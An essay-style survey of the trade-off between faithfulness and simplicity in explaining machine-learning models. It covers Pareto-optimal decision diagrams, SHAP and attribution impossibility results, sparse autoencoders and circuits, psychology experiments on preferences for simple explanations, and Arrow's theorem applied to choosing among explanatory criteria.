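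Torfah and colleagues' main example is an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera. A black box takes in the time of day, the clouds and the starting position, and outputs whether the camera system should be trusted. They show three of the diagrams that describe this black box. Diagrams get a higher explainability score for having fewer nodes and for using conditions that the user has marked as preferable.

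| Diagram | Fidelity | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful of the three | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Most explainable of the three | 0.61 | 0.95 |

According to the middle diagram, the black box treats the camera system as reliable in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within half a metre. Moving from the most faithful diagram to this one loses 4 points of fidelity and gains 18 points of explainability. Moving on to the third diagram loses another 29 points of fidelity and gains only 6 of explainability. A user who sees all three can tell when further simplification loses a lot of fidelity for little gain in explainability.

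Choosing by a weighted total of the two scores can miss some of the options. Suppose a fourth diagram scored 0.92 for fidelity and 0.78 for explainability. None of the others would dominate it, but no weighting would give it the highest total. It would beat the middle diagram only if fidelity had at least 5.5 times the weight of explainability, and the most faithful diagram only if fidelity had at most 3.5 times the weight. A user who wanted the simplest diagram with at least 0.91 fidelity would choose the fourth one, but would never find it by trying different weights.

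Torfah and colleagues tested the method on this black box and two neural networks, one that approves loans and one that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a problem. They found seven points on the frontier for the aircraft, seven for the loans and four for the theorem prover. With larger samples of the black boxes' behaviour, the numbers fell to five, four and three, so some of the original points may have been due to chance in the sampling.

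The sample sizes also depend on the optimistic assumption that some diagram in the class matches the black box perfectly. With this assumption, 333 samples were enough for the aircraft, but the paper's formula requires about 14,000 without it. The assumption may be true of the aircraft's black box, which was itself a decision tree, but there is less reason to expect it of the neural networks. Where the assumption is true, the small diagram can replace the black box, as Rudin advises.

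Computing the frontier is slow, and *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* describes a faster method. A quick search proposes decision trees, and a logic solver checks whether a slightly better tree exists near each one. On the two main test problems where the 2021 program finished within 20 minutes, the quick search alone found eight of the twelve points on the true frontier. On two larger problems, the 2021 program returned nothing in that time, while the new method returned at least four trees for each and confirmed two of them as locally optimal.

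The solver's improvements can be tiny. In the aircraft example, it replaced a tree with a fidelity of 0.916 by one with 0.918 and the same explainability, a difference of about one sampled case. The experiments guaranteed, with 90 per cent confidence, only that each measured fidelity was within 25 percentage points of the true value. The actual errors are probably much smaller, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is still too small to justify preferring either tree.

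Faster search finds more of the frontier between faithfulness and simplicity but doesn't move it. Once the permitted conditions and the way of scoring simplicity are fixed, the black box determines the frontier. New conditions can shift it, as a column for whether the number of raised switches was odd or even did for the ten-switch light. Faithfulness and simplicity conflict unless one diagram is both the most faithful and the simplest.

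### Contributions that add up exactly

Shapley values, which Watson adapted to suit the person asking, are another common way to summarise a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call their version SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the average prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

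In the example of the two drugs, the risk of a fall is 10 per cent with neither drug, 20 per cent with only one and 60 per cent with both, so the average over the four equal groups is 27.5 per cent. Learning that a patient takes drug A raises her expected risk to 40 per cent, a change of 12.5 points. Learning that she also takes drug B raises it to 60 per cent, a change of 20 points. If we learn about drug B first, B contributes 12.5 points and A contributes 20. Each drug's contribution is the average over the two orders, 16.25 points, and the two contributions add up to the 32.5-point difference between her risk and the average patient's.

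Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

- The contributions add up to the prediction.
- An input that is missing contributes nothing.
- If a model changes so that an input matters at least as much in every combination, its contribution doesn't go down.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that LIME's objective must have no penalty for complexity if it is to produce SHAP values. SHAP therefore has no built-in preference for short explanations, and a model with 130 inputs can get 130 contributions. A user can choose to read only the largest five, but those five no longer add up to the prediction.

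The exact total can also mislead people about what the parts mean. If the patient asks how much her risk would fall if she stopped taking drug A, the answer is 40 points, from 60 to 20 per cent. SHAP gives 16.25 points. Both numbers are correct, but the SHAP value describes how she differs from the average patient, not what would happen if she stopped taking the drug.

### Why attributions can fail to answer what-if questions

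*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects attribution methods that are complete and linear. An attribution method gives each input a number. It is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference case. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

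With one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the function's output minus its output at the baseline. For x² at x = 1, where the slope is 2, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. A baseline of −1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, although the output is sensitive to x. A baseline of 2 gives 1 − 4 = −3, although raising x from 1 raises the output.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this second assumption.

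Suppose an applicant wants to infer from an attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. Let p be her chance of answering correctly in the worst case where it would raise the score, and q her chance in the worst case where it would lower it. Then

p + q ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof keeps a model's behaviour near her case fixed and bends the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. There is therefore a model in which a higher income helps and one in which it hurts, both with the same attribution, and nobody who sees only that number can tell them apart.

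Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether worst cases arise in networks that nobody had deliberately altered to produce them. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and checked whether explanation methods could be used to predict if a small increase in an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to small changes in that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image data sets. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps as people use them, because the questions concerned single pixels and people look at whole regions.

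These mistakes could matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's result. But a criterion can have a Shapley value near zero and still affect the result, as the example of x² with its baseline at −1 shows.

The theorem doesn't apply to other explanations. The plain gradient correctly answers questions about small enough changes, though its scope is narrow, like that of the line 2x − 1. If a model is linear, all the methods in the experiments recover its behaviour. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change too abruptly. By their formula, five runs at random points give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting that a 5 per cent change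 in one input can move the output by 1 per cent. If ten inputs may have to change together, this takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Users should settle on a question before choosing an explanation. A patient who wonders about drug A can get an exact, short and relevant answer by running the model twice, once with the drug and once without, but she has to know what to ask.

Adding terms for groups of inputs can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but shows that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where attributions to single inputs fail. In the drug example, the patient can work out the effect of stopping either drug if the explanation gives 10 points to each drug alone and 30 more to the combination.

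### Features and circuits inside a network

Crook and colleagues think that, with systematic work on a network's internals, researchers can build explanations that are both faithful and complete. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list as a sum of a few of them. If a is the original list and â is the rewritten one, a typical version minimises

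‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is never negative. The first term measures how badly the sum reconstructs the original, and the second discourages the use of many features. Raising λ gives a shorter description and usually a larger error.

Suppose the list is (3, 2, 1) and the dictionary has one feature for each position. The list's squared length is 14. Using only the first feature leaves out 5 of that, an error of 36 per cent. Using the first two leaves an error of 7 per cent, and using all three leaves none. If the dictionary also had a feature pointing in the direction (3, 2, 1), that feature alone could reconstruct the list perfectly.

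A better dictionary can therefore shift the curve. But a dictionary with a separate feature for every list the network produces would be a useless lookup table, even though it would describe each list with one feature and no errors. The number of active features measures how short each description is. The simplicity of the whole explanation also depends on how many features the dictionary contains and whether anyone can say what they stand for.

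A description with a small reconstruction error can still leave out what matters. If the next layer uses only the third number in the list, the description with two features has lost everything relevant, even though its error is only 7 per cent. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much the network's output changes.

In Madsen and colleagues' language model, the part that a simple summary leaves unnamed corresponds to the reconstruction error. This error mattered less in their larger models, so greater scale eased the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity but did not remove it.

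A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two names should come next in a sentence. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by three standards:

- It is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole network when they disable everything else.
- It is complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes, so that disabling the same parts in the circuit and in the whole network has the same effect.
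- It is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

These standards can pull in different directions when a network has a backup. Suppose components A and B can each do the task alone. The circuit that contains only A is faithful and minimal but not complete, because disabling A stops the circuit and leaves the whole network working. Adding B makes the circuit complete. It also makes it look wasteful, since disabling either component alone now changes nothing. (The bank that lends to anyone who is rich or white has the same structure.)

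Whether completeness and minimality conflict here depends on the definition of minimality. If a component counts as necessary only when disabling it alone makes a difference, the circuit with both components, A and B, is not minimal. A common definition also allows researchers to disable other components first. B is necessary once A is disabled, and vice versa, so both belong in the circuit and the conflict disappears.

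A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. They can set its activity to zero or to its average over other inputs, and the same circuit can score well with one method and badly with the other, much as the attribution for x² changed with the baseline. Even a perfect score applies only to the inputs they tested. A circuit that handles two names in short English sentences may play no part in long sentences or French ones.

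## What people gain and lose from simpler explanations

An engineer could read a perfectly faithful description of a circuit and still misunderstand what the network does. To judge whether an explanation informs people, we have to check what they believe after reading it.

An explanation of a model is sound if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it covers everything that affects the model's output. Simplifying can reduce either. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who has missed a payment, and also everyone who has both a low income and a new address. These three facts give eight kinds of applicant, which we can assume are equally common. The lender could offer either of two short explanations:

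- "The model refuses people who have missed a payment" is sound but incomplete. An applicant who takes it for the whole rule will wrongly expect approval for people with a low income, a new address and no missed payments.
- "The model refuses people who have missed a payment or have a low income" is unsound. An applicant who believes it will wrongly expect refusal for people with a low income, an old address and no missed payments.

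If the applicant thinks the true explanation is complete, she will be wrong about one kind of applicant in eight, just as she would be with the false one. But the lender can add "among other reasons" to the true explanation, so that she at least knows she hasn't heard the whole rule.

### Diagnosing an alien

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested how strongly people favour simple explanations by asking students to diagnose Treda, an imaginary alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only spots.

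When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation. This could be sensible, since having one rare disease is more likely than having two. So Lombrozo told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's always affected 50, while the numbers for Morad's and Humel varied between groups of 18 students. In another experiment, 108 students got no figures but watched aliens appear on a screen, 75 for each disease, and those that had the disease showed a visible sign.

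| Odds of Morad's and Humel together against Tritchet's | Aliens out of 750 with both Morad's and Humel | Chose Tritchet's after reading figures | Chose Tritchet's after watching aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 10 to 9 | 56 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 1 | 100 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 to 1 | 504 | 39% | 41% |

(The second column assumes that having one disease doesn't affect the chance of having another.)

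The students responded to the odds, but they also favoured the single disease. As a group, those who read the figures behaved as if one disease started out about four times as likely as two (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6), so they would split evenly only when the two-disease explanation was about four times as probable. For those who watched the aliens, the single disease's starting advantage was only about 2 to 1.

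These are averages, and each student saw only one set of odds. If every student had needed odds of 4 to 1, none would have chosen Tritchet's at 10 to 1, but 7 of 18 did. Some students must have needed much higher odds or ignored probability altogether.

Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, so choosing the less probable one wasn't necessarily a mistake. But some students also seem to have misjudged the probabilities. After watching the aliens, students estimated how common each disease was. Tritchet's, the simple explanation, affected about 7 per cent of aliens. When the odds were 2 to 1 against it, students who had chosen it guessed 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen the two diseases guessed 8. At 10 to 1, the guesses were 29 and 10 per cent. The difference at 10 to 1 wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the overall effect was. Students who chose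 the simple explanation when it was probable didn't overestimate, so Lombrozo thinks committing to it inflated the other students' estimates.

Lombrozo removed most of the students' bias towards the simpler explanation by adding one sentence, which said that about 73 aliens had both Morad's and Humel. Without that sentence, 61 per cent of students chose the single disease, Tritchet's, even though the odds were 3 to 2 in favour of two diseases. In another group that was given the sentence, 17 per cent chose Tritchet's. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a smaller effect, and 46 per cent still chose Tritchet's. Most students could have worked out the number themselves. Of those who had read the figures correctly, 69 per cent solved a similar problem on the next page.

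### Forgetting what is absent

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, suggest that people oversimplify partly because they overlook absent causes. In their example, a museum clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems. Worn gears would make it run slow, and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. Suppose the three faults are independent, equally common and certain to have their effects.

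| Share of clocks with each fault | Chance of misplaced spring-plugs only | Chance of worn gears and a winding malfunction only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

If the faults are rare, the one-fault explanation is four times as likely as the two-fault explanation. If they are common, the two-fault explanation is four times as likely, because a clock with only one fault would have to be free of two common ones. Someone who ignores the absent faults in the second case compares only the probability of the one fault, 80 per cent, with that of the two faults together, 64 per cent, and chooses the simpler explanation.

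In three studies, 982 people in the United States tended to reason this way even when the explanations stated which causes were absent. The bias shrank when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made the absences harder to ignore, for example by describing them as causes of other effects.

The same calculation makes the choices of Lombrozo's students look more surprising. If "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" means that Treda has no other disease, odds of 10 to 1 against it become about 290 to 1, because very few aliens have neither of the two common diseases. But the students didn't read it that way, so Lombrozo used the lower odds, which also made the test more cautious.

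### When people want more causes

People seem to prefer complexity in many everyday explanations. Zemla and colleagues collected 24 answers to questions about topics such as history, law and public health from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. People gave higher quality ratings to the answers they rated as more complex, with a correlation of 0.49. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn, discussing the study in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, notes that this is far from the usual view that simplicity is a virtue.

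The better answers might have been better for other reasons, so Zemla and colleagues ran an experiment. For each of six questions, such as why China's population was growing despite its one-child policy, they wrote two answers citing different causes, then showed 90 people either one of the answers or both joined together. Of these people, 75 rated the joined answers higher on average. But the joined answers were also longer and more detailed, so the experiment can't show that the number of causes alone made the difference.

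These ratings can't simply reflect how likely the answers were to be true, because two claims together are never more likely to be true than either one alone. One answer about China cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy took effect.

The results are compatible with Lombrozo's because the tasks differ. Treda's diseases are competing explanations, and Tritchet's by itself accounts for all the symptoms. The causes in the Reddit answers can work together, so leaving one out may leave part of the outcome unexplained. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Hahn suggests that several causes may persuade people as several arguments do. Another commentary, the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, proposes that people have learned that events of this kind have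 many causes. People did expect several causes before they read the answers, but they also tended to like joined answers with more causes than they had asked for.

Later experiments also found that the preference for simpler explanations depends on the task. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults strongly preferred simplicity when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects. The preference was modest when either one cause or two could explain a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. In five experiments, Zemla (2023) found that people prefer simplicity less strongly when explanations describe how the causes bring about the effect.

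### Likely in advance, or a good fit

*Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) proposes that people use simplicity and complexity to judge different things. One group was asked whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease that can cause two symptoms or two diseases that can cause one symptom each. This group favoured the single disease, by 1.23 standard deviations from the midpoint of the scale. Another group was asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, given its diseases, and favoured the elf with two diseases, by 0.60 standard deviations.

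Nothing in the problem justifies the second judgement. If every disease produces each of its symptoms 60 per cent of the time, independently, 36 per cent of the elves in either group will develop both symptoms. People seem to assume more causes give a better fit, just as they assume fewer causes are more likely in advance.

When Johnson and colleagues asked people which explanation was best overall, people preferred simpler explanations less strongly if causes only sometimes produced their effects, and less strongly for social events than for physical ones. On a scale from −5 for one cause to 5 for two, the average was −2.76 for physical events with reliable causes and −1.22 for social events with unreliable ones, so people still leaned towards one cause even where this preference was weakest.

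Johnson and colleagues also use a plane crash to show when simplicity is a good sign of truth. Suppose the landing system, the wings and the engine each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A landing-system failure is then 1,000 times as likely in advance as a failure of both the wings and the engine. If either would certainly cause a crash, someone who knows only that the plane crashed should prefer the simpler explanation. But suppose witnesses also saw black smoke from the engine. If a landing-system failure would produce both the crash and the smoke only once in 10,000 times, while a failure of both the wings and the engine would always produce them, the more complex explanation is ten times as likely as the simpler one.

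Choosing the explanation with fewer causes is reasonable if the causes are rare and the rival explanations fit the evidence equally well. It misleads people when the causes are common or the simpler explanation fits badly. People may also prefer simpler explanations for reasons other than truth. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, reports seven experiments in which Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison asked 2,820 people to judge simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. People had similar preferences whether they were explaining the outcome or choosing how to bring it about, so they may like simple explanations partly for the same reason they like efficient methods. Their preference for simplicity often shrank or reversed when they learned how common or reliable the causes were.

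### What users do with a clear model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clear models help people know when to rely on them, in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The models were functionally identical, but some participants could see how the model worked while others saw a black box, and the number of inputs also varied. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people saw, not from how well the model predicted.

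Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. The model was therefore simple in Watson and Floridi's sense, which they measure by the error of Alice's own model. But the study didn't find that these people followed the model's predictions more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If so, showing people how a model works can make their task harder, even though it makes the model easier to predict.

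Grote and Buchholz cite two other studies with discouraging results. In one, Bell and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable and black-box models in two real policy settings. They tested whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked participants how well they felt they understood the model. Black boxes could be as easy to understand as interpretable models, and they suggest that more information about a model may confuse people. The finding is a reason not to assume that a model's form makes it easy to understand. It doesn't show that people understood the black boxes well, since they may have understood both kinds badly.

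Kaur and colleagues (2024) found that people using interpretable models became overconfident in the predictions, even obviously wrong ones. This overconfidence may not be limited to people using models, since Tešić and Hahn report that people consistently become more confident in an event or phenomenon when someone offers an explanation of it.

Guo and colleagues' 2025 reanalysis of the experiment with fake hotel reviews raises a similar doubt, because highlighting random words helped people nearly as much as the real explanation did.

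### If simplicity brings no benefit

Such results suggest an argument against the trade-off that doesn't depend on finding an accurate simple model. If interpretability doesn't help people, nobody has a reason to give up accuracy for it. Grote and Buchholz call this pragmatic eliminativism and give several reasons to doubt it. The studies' participants were typically students or people recruited online, not experts. They had no proper incentives to do well and were using the models for the first time. Information overload might wear off with practice, but testing this would require studies that follow people for longer.

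How much these objections matter depends on who needs the explanation. A doctor who uses a model every day has expertise, strong reasons to make the right decision and time to get used to the model, so a single session with online volunteers is poor evidence about her. It is better evidence about someone refused a loan, who usually has no training and may see only one explanation from the lender, with no chance to get used to them. But a refused applicant has far more at stake than a volunteer and might read the explanation more carefully.

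The objections show that these studies can't rule out that interpretability helps doctors, but not that it does. Grote and Buchholz accept that if several meta-analyses of realistic studies found no benefit, this would undermine talk of a trade-off.

The studies also found a benefit, which further weakens the argument. People were better at predicting the output of a clear model with few inputs, which is useful to an applicant who wants to know what the model would decide if her income rose. The experiments also did not test every use of a simple model. For example, Rudin's power engineers used a readable model to find problems in the data, and a defendant who can see three short rules can check whether the court has his age right.

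The finding about mistakes is a more serious problem for simple models, because the combined accuracy of the person and the model is often what matters. Suppose a black box is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor corrects 2 of its 10 mistakes. An interpretable model is right in only 88, but she corrects 5 of its 12 mistakes. If she never overrules a correct answer, she gets 92 cases right with the black box and 93 with the interpretable model. Grote and Buchholz mention the hope that a doctor with an interpretable model could outperform a more accurate black box, but the experiments make them cautious. If clarity makes her notice fewer mistakes, as it did for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants, the interpretable model could be both less accurate and less often corrected. If she corrected only 1 of its 12 mistakes, they would get 89 cases right.

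### Form or measured understanding

Grote and Buchholz also describe what they call conceptual eliminativism, the view that interpretability is too vague for anyone to say that it conflicts with accuracy. On this view, researchers should first define interpretability clearly or replace it with properties they can measure. To measure simplicity, they would have to choose between an explanation's form and how well people understand it.

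A model's form, such as its number of rules, is easier to measure than how well people understand it, and measuring form is enough for some purposes, including limiting overfitting. But someone who recommends a model because people will understand it is making a claim about people, and the experiments show that the number of rules can be weak evidence for that claim. In that case, an explanation should count as simple if its intended users understand it well enough for what they have to do with it.

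Asking people whether they understand or like an explanation isn't enough to judge how good it is. Lombrozo's students found improbable diagnoses satisfying, the Reddit raters liked extra causes whether or not they were true, and Kaur and colleagues' participants were confident in wrong predictions. In three studies, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017, *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*) found that people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the inferences their current task required. This suggests that people are sensitive to relevance, but a high rating doesn't show that they would draw those inferences correctly.

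A better test is to have people use the explanation. A loan applicant could predict what the model would decide if she borrowed less, and a doctor could look for cases in which the model is wrong. The same explanation could work for the applicant but not for the doctor, because the people who saw a clear model with few inputs predicted its decisions well, but clarity made people worse at catching its mistakes.

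## Choosing an explanation when the desiderata still conflict

After testing several explanations on the people who will use them, we may still find that the most accurate one is hard to follow and the easiest one is often wrong. We can discard any explanation that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, but we need a rule to choose among the rest.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest rule is to give each desideratum a weight and pick the explanation with the highest weighted total. Here are three explanations with invented scores between 0 and 1.

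| Option | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 |

If accuracy has weight w and simplicity has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- A: 0.10 + 0.85w
- B: 0.50
- C: 0.95 − 0.85w

B beats A only if w is less than about 0.47, and it beats C only if w is more than about 0.53. No weight meets both conditions, so B never ranks first. Yet neither A nor C dominates B, and B is the only option that scores at least 0.4 on both desiderata.

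B loses because giving A to half of the users and C to the other half would produce an average of 0.525 on each desideratum, slightly above B's 0.5. But half of the users would then get an explanation they can't follow, and the other half would get one that is mostly wrong.

Bertsimas and colleagues point out that their method can miss models on the frontier because it minimises a weighted sum of error and difficulty. Even in their small example of estimating a child's age, some models on the frontier don't minimise that sum under any weight.

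Multiplying the scores avoids the problem here, since A and C both get 0.095 while B gets 0.25. But we need a better reason to multiply than that it selects the option we like. Suppose accuracy is the chance that an explanation is right, simplicity is the chance that a user understands it, and the two are independent. Their product is then the chance that the explanation is right and the user understands it, so multiplying is the right rule if we want to maximize that chance.

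### Floors and tie-breaks

We could set a floor for each score, as Watson and Floridi do with their three thresholds, instead of weighing the scores. A floor of 0.4 on both scores selects B. But the result depends heavily on the floor chosen. A floor of 0.6 rejects all three options, and a floor of 0.05 accepts them all. Floors also rule out near misses. With a floor of 0.4, an option that scores 0.39 for accuracy and 0.95 for simplicity fails, while one that scores 0.40 on both passes. Floors are easiest to defend when the situation sets the limit, as when a form has room for only six lines.

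Another approach is to set a floor on one desideratum and pick the best option on the other. Bertsimas and colleagues describe finding the best-performing model at a given level of interpretability as a fundamental problem of their field. With no floor on simplicity, this rule selects A. Raising the floor to 0.4 selects B, and raising it to 0.9 selects C. As with the aircraft diagrams, the rule can reach a compromise that no weights would select. It also shows that moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 0.45, and moving on to C lowers it by another 0.40.

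A stricter rule puts accuracy first and uses simplicity only to break ties. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who argued that accuracy is valuable in itself, while the other criteria for choosing theories matter only as signs of it. Okasha objects that if there are several other criteria, it's unclear which should break a tie first. His more important objection is that real data contain noise, so the theory that fits them best may have overfitted. That objection is weaker if accuracy means accuracy on new cases.

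Exact ties are also rare. A model that is right in 80.01 per cent of cases would beat one that is right in 80 per cent, even if it were a thousand times as long. We could count small differences as ties, say those of up to 1.5 percentage points, but then the rule can prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Model | Accuracy | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 30 |
| Y | 79% | 10 |
| Z | 78% | 3 |

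Explanation Y counts as tied with explanation X on accuracy and is simpler, so Y beats X. Explanation Z beats Y for the same reason. But X is 2 points more accurate than Z, too large a gap to count as a tie, so X beats Z.

We can avoid the circle by picking the simplest model within 1.5 points of the most accurate one, which amounts to searching the Rashomon set for a simple model. This rule picks Y. If X becomes unavailable, though, Y is the most accurate model left and Z is within 1.5 points of it, so the rule picks Z. The choice between Y and Z depends on X, even though the rule never picks X. This dependence can be defended, though it may look irrational, because choosing Z while X is available means giving up 2 points of accuracy.

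### Shared criteria without a shared formula

Scientists face the same problem when they choose between theories. In a 1977 essay, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists have no shared algorithm for weighing these criteria. Two scientists with the same evidence and criteria can therefore choose different theories without either being irrational.

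Kuhn attributes part of the difficulty to ambiguity in the criteria. Copernicus's astronomy was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took just as much work. Okasha replies that we can split simplicity into economical mathematics and easy calculation. This removes the ambiguity but adds a criterion to weigh, so he considers weighing the criteria to be the fundamental problem.

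### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn thought that there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha considers a more worrying possibility, that there is no acceptable way at all. His argument uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about how a society can combine its members' preferences. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst. A rule then has to combine these rankings into a single overall ranking. Applied to theories, Arrow's four conditions are:

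- However the criteria rank the theories, the rule produces an overall ranking.
- If every criterion ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria order those two, not on where they place other theories.
- No single criterion always gets its way whenever it ranks one theory above another.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options and the criteria do nothing but rank them.

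Majority voting shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose three criteria rank three explanations as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P | Q | R |
| Simplicity | Q | R | P |
| Relevance | R | P | Q |

Suppose there are three explanations, P, Q and R. P beats Q on accuracy and relevance, Q beats R on accuracy and simplicity, and R beats P on simplicity and relevance. Each explanation loses to another by two criteria to one, so counting criteria gives no overall ranking.

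Awarding 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last always produces a ranking (possibly with ties), but it breaks the third condition. Suppose accuracy ranks the explanations P, R, Q and simplicity ranks them Q, P, R. P gets 3 points and Q gets 2. If only R's position changes, so that accuracy ranks them P, Q, R and simplicity ranks them Q, R, P, then P gets 2 points and Q gets 3. The order of P and Q has reversed, although P is still more accurate and Q is still simpler.

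Putting accuracy first and using simplicity to break ties meets the first three conditions but breaks the fourth, because accuracy always gets its way.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting works. Okasha doesn't think this helps much, because scientists often compare more than two theories, as climate researchers do with their models. Looking only for the best theory instead of a full ranking doesn't help either, since similar impossibility results hold under quite reasonable assumptions.

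A universal conflict between accuracy and simplicity might make it easier to find a rule for combining their rankings. If every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, some combinations of rankings could never occur, and the rule wouldn't have to cover them. Okasha doubts that the conflict is universal, or that it would exclude the combinations that need to be ruled out. A rule can also meet the conditions and still be useless. For example, if accuracy and simplicity were the only criteria and always ranked the options in opposite orders, a rule that declared every option equally good would meet the other three conditions.

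### Measuring more than the order

Okasha's preferred solution is to use more information than rankings contain, an idea he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another, or how a gain on one criterion compares with a loss on another. The rule needs some comparison between criteria, because measuring the gaps within each criterion isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

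A weak kind of comparison between criteria is enough to choose an explanation. If each criterion has its own units but a natural zero and no negative values, as length does, we can compare percentages. For example, one theory might have 10 per cent less scope than another but be 15 per cent more accurate. A rule that multiplies the scores needs only this kind of comparison, while a rule that adds them needs a stronger one.

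| Change to the other criterion | P's total | Q's total | P's product | Q's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Units half as large, so scores double | 8 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Zero moved, so scores rise by 10 | 17 | 16 | 66 | 39 |

Changing the units reverses the order of the totals but not the order of the products. Moving the zero does reverse the order of the products, so multiplying makes sense only if a score of zero means "none".

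Okasha gives two examples of rules that use more than rankings. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Akaike's criterion subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood. Both rules meet all of Arrow's conditions except the first, since the numbers they use can't take every possible value. Okasha shows that Arrow's theorem would still apply if the rules used only the order of those numbers, so this restriction doesn't explain how they escape it.

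But many other rules would escape Arrow's result in the same way, such as one that subtracts twice the number of parameters. Okasha therefore says that escaping Arrow's result may bring back Kuhn's problem, that there are many acceptable rules and no way to choose among them. Akaike's penalty of one unit per parameter does have a justification, but it depends on the aim of predicting new cases, so someone with a different aim has no reason to adopt it.

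### Replies to Okasha

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to a paper with the same main title, argues that in most interesting cases we can only rank theories on each criterion and can't compare one criterion with another. We can count the parameters of a statistical model, but when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. Stegenga also says that two criteria can be compared only if they share a scale.

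In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha replies that he claimed only that richer measurement sometimes works, so he sees little real disagreement. He rejects the claim about a shared scale because percentages allow comparisons between criteria with different units. We often have numbers for explanations of machine-learning models, such as error rates and how often users correctly predict the model's output. The theorem is a more serious problem for explanations of a famine or a war, where we may have only rankings.

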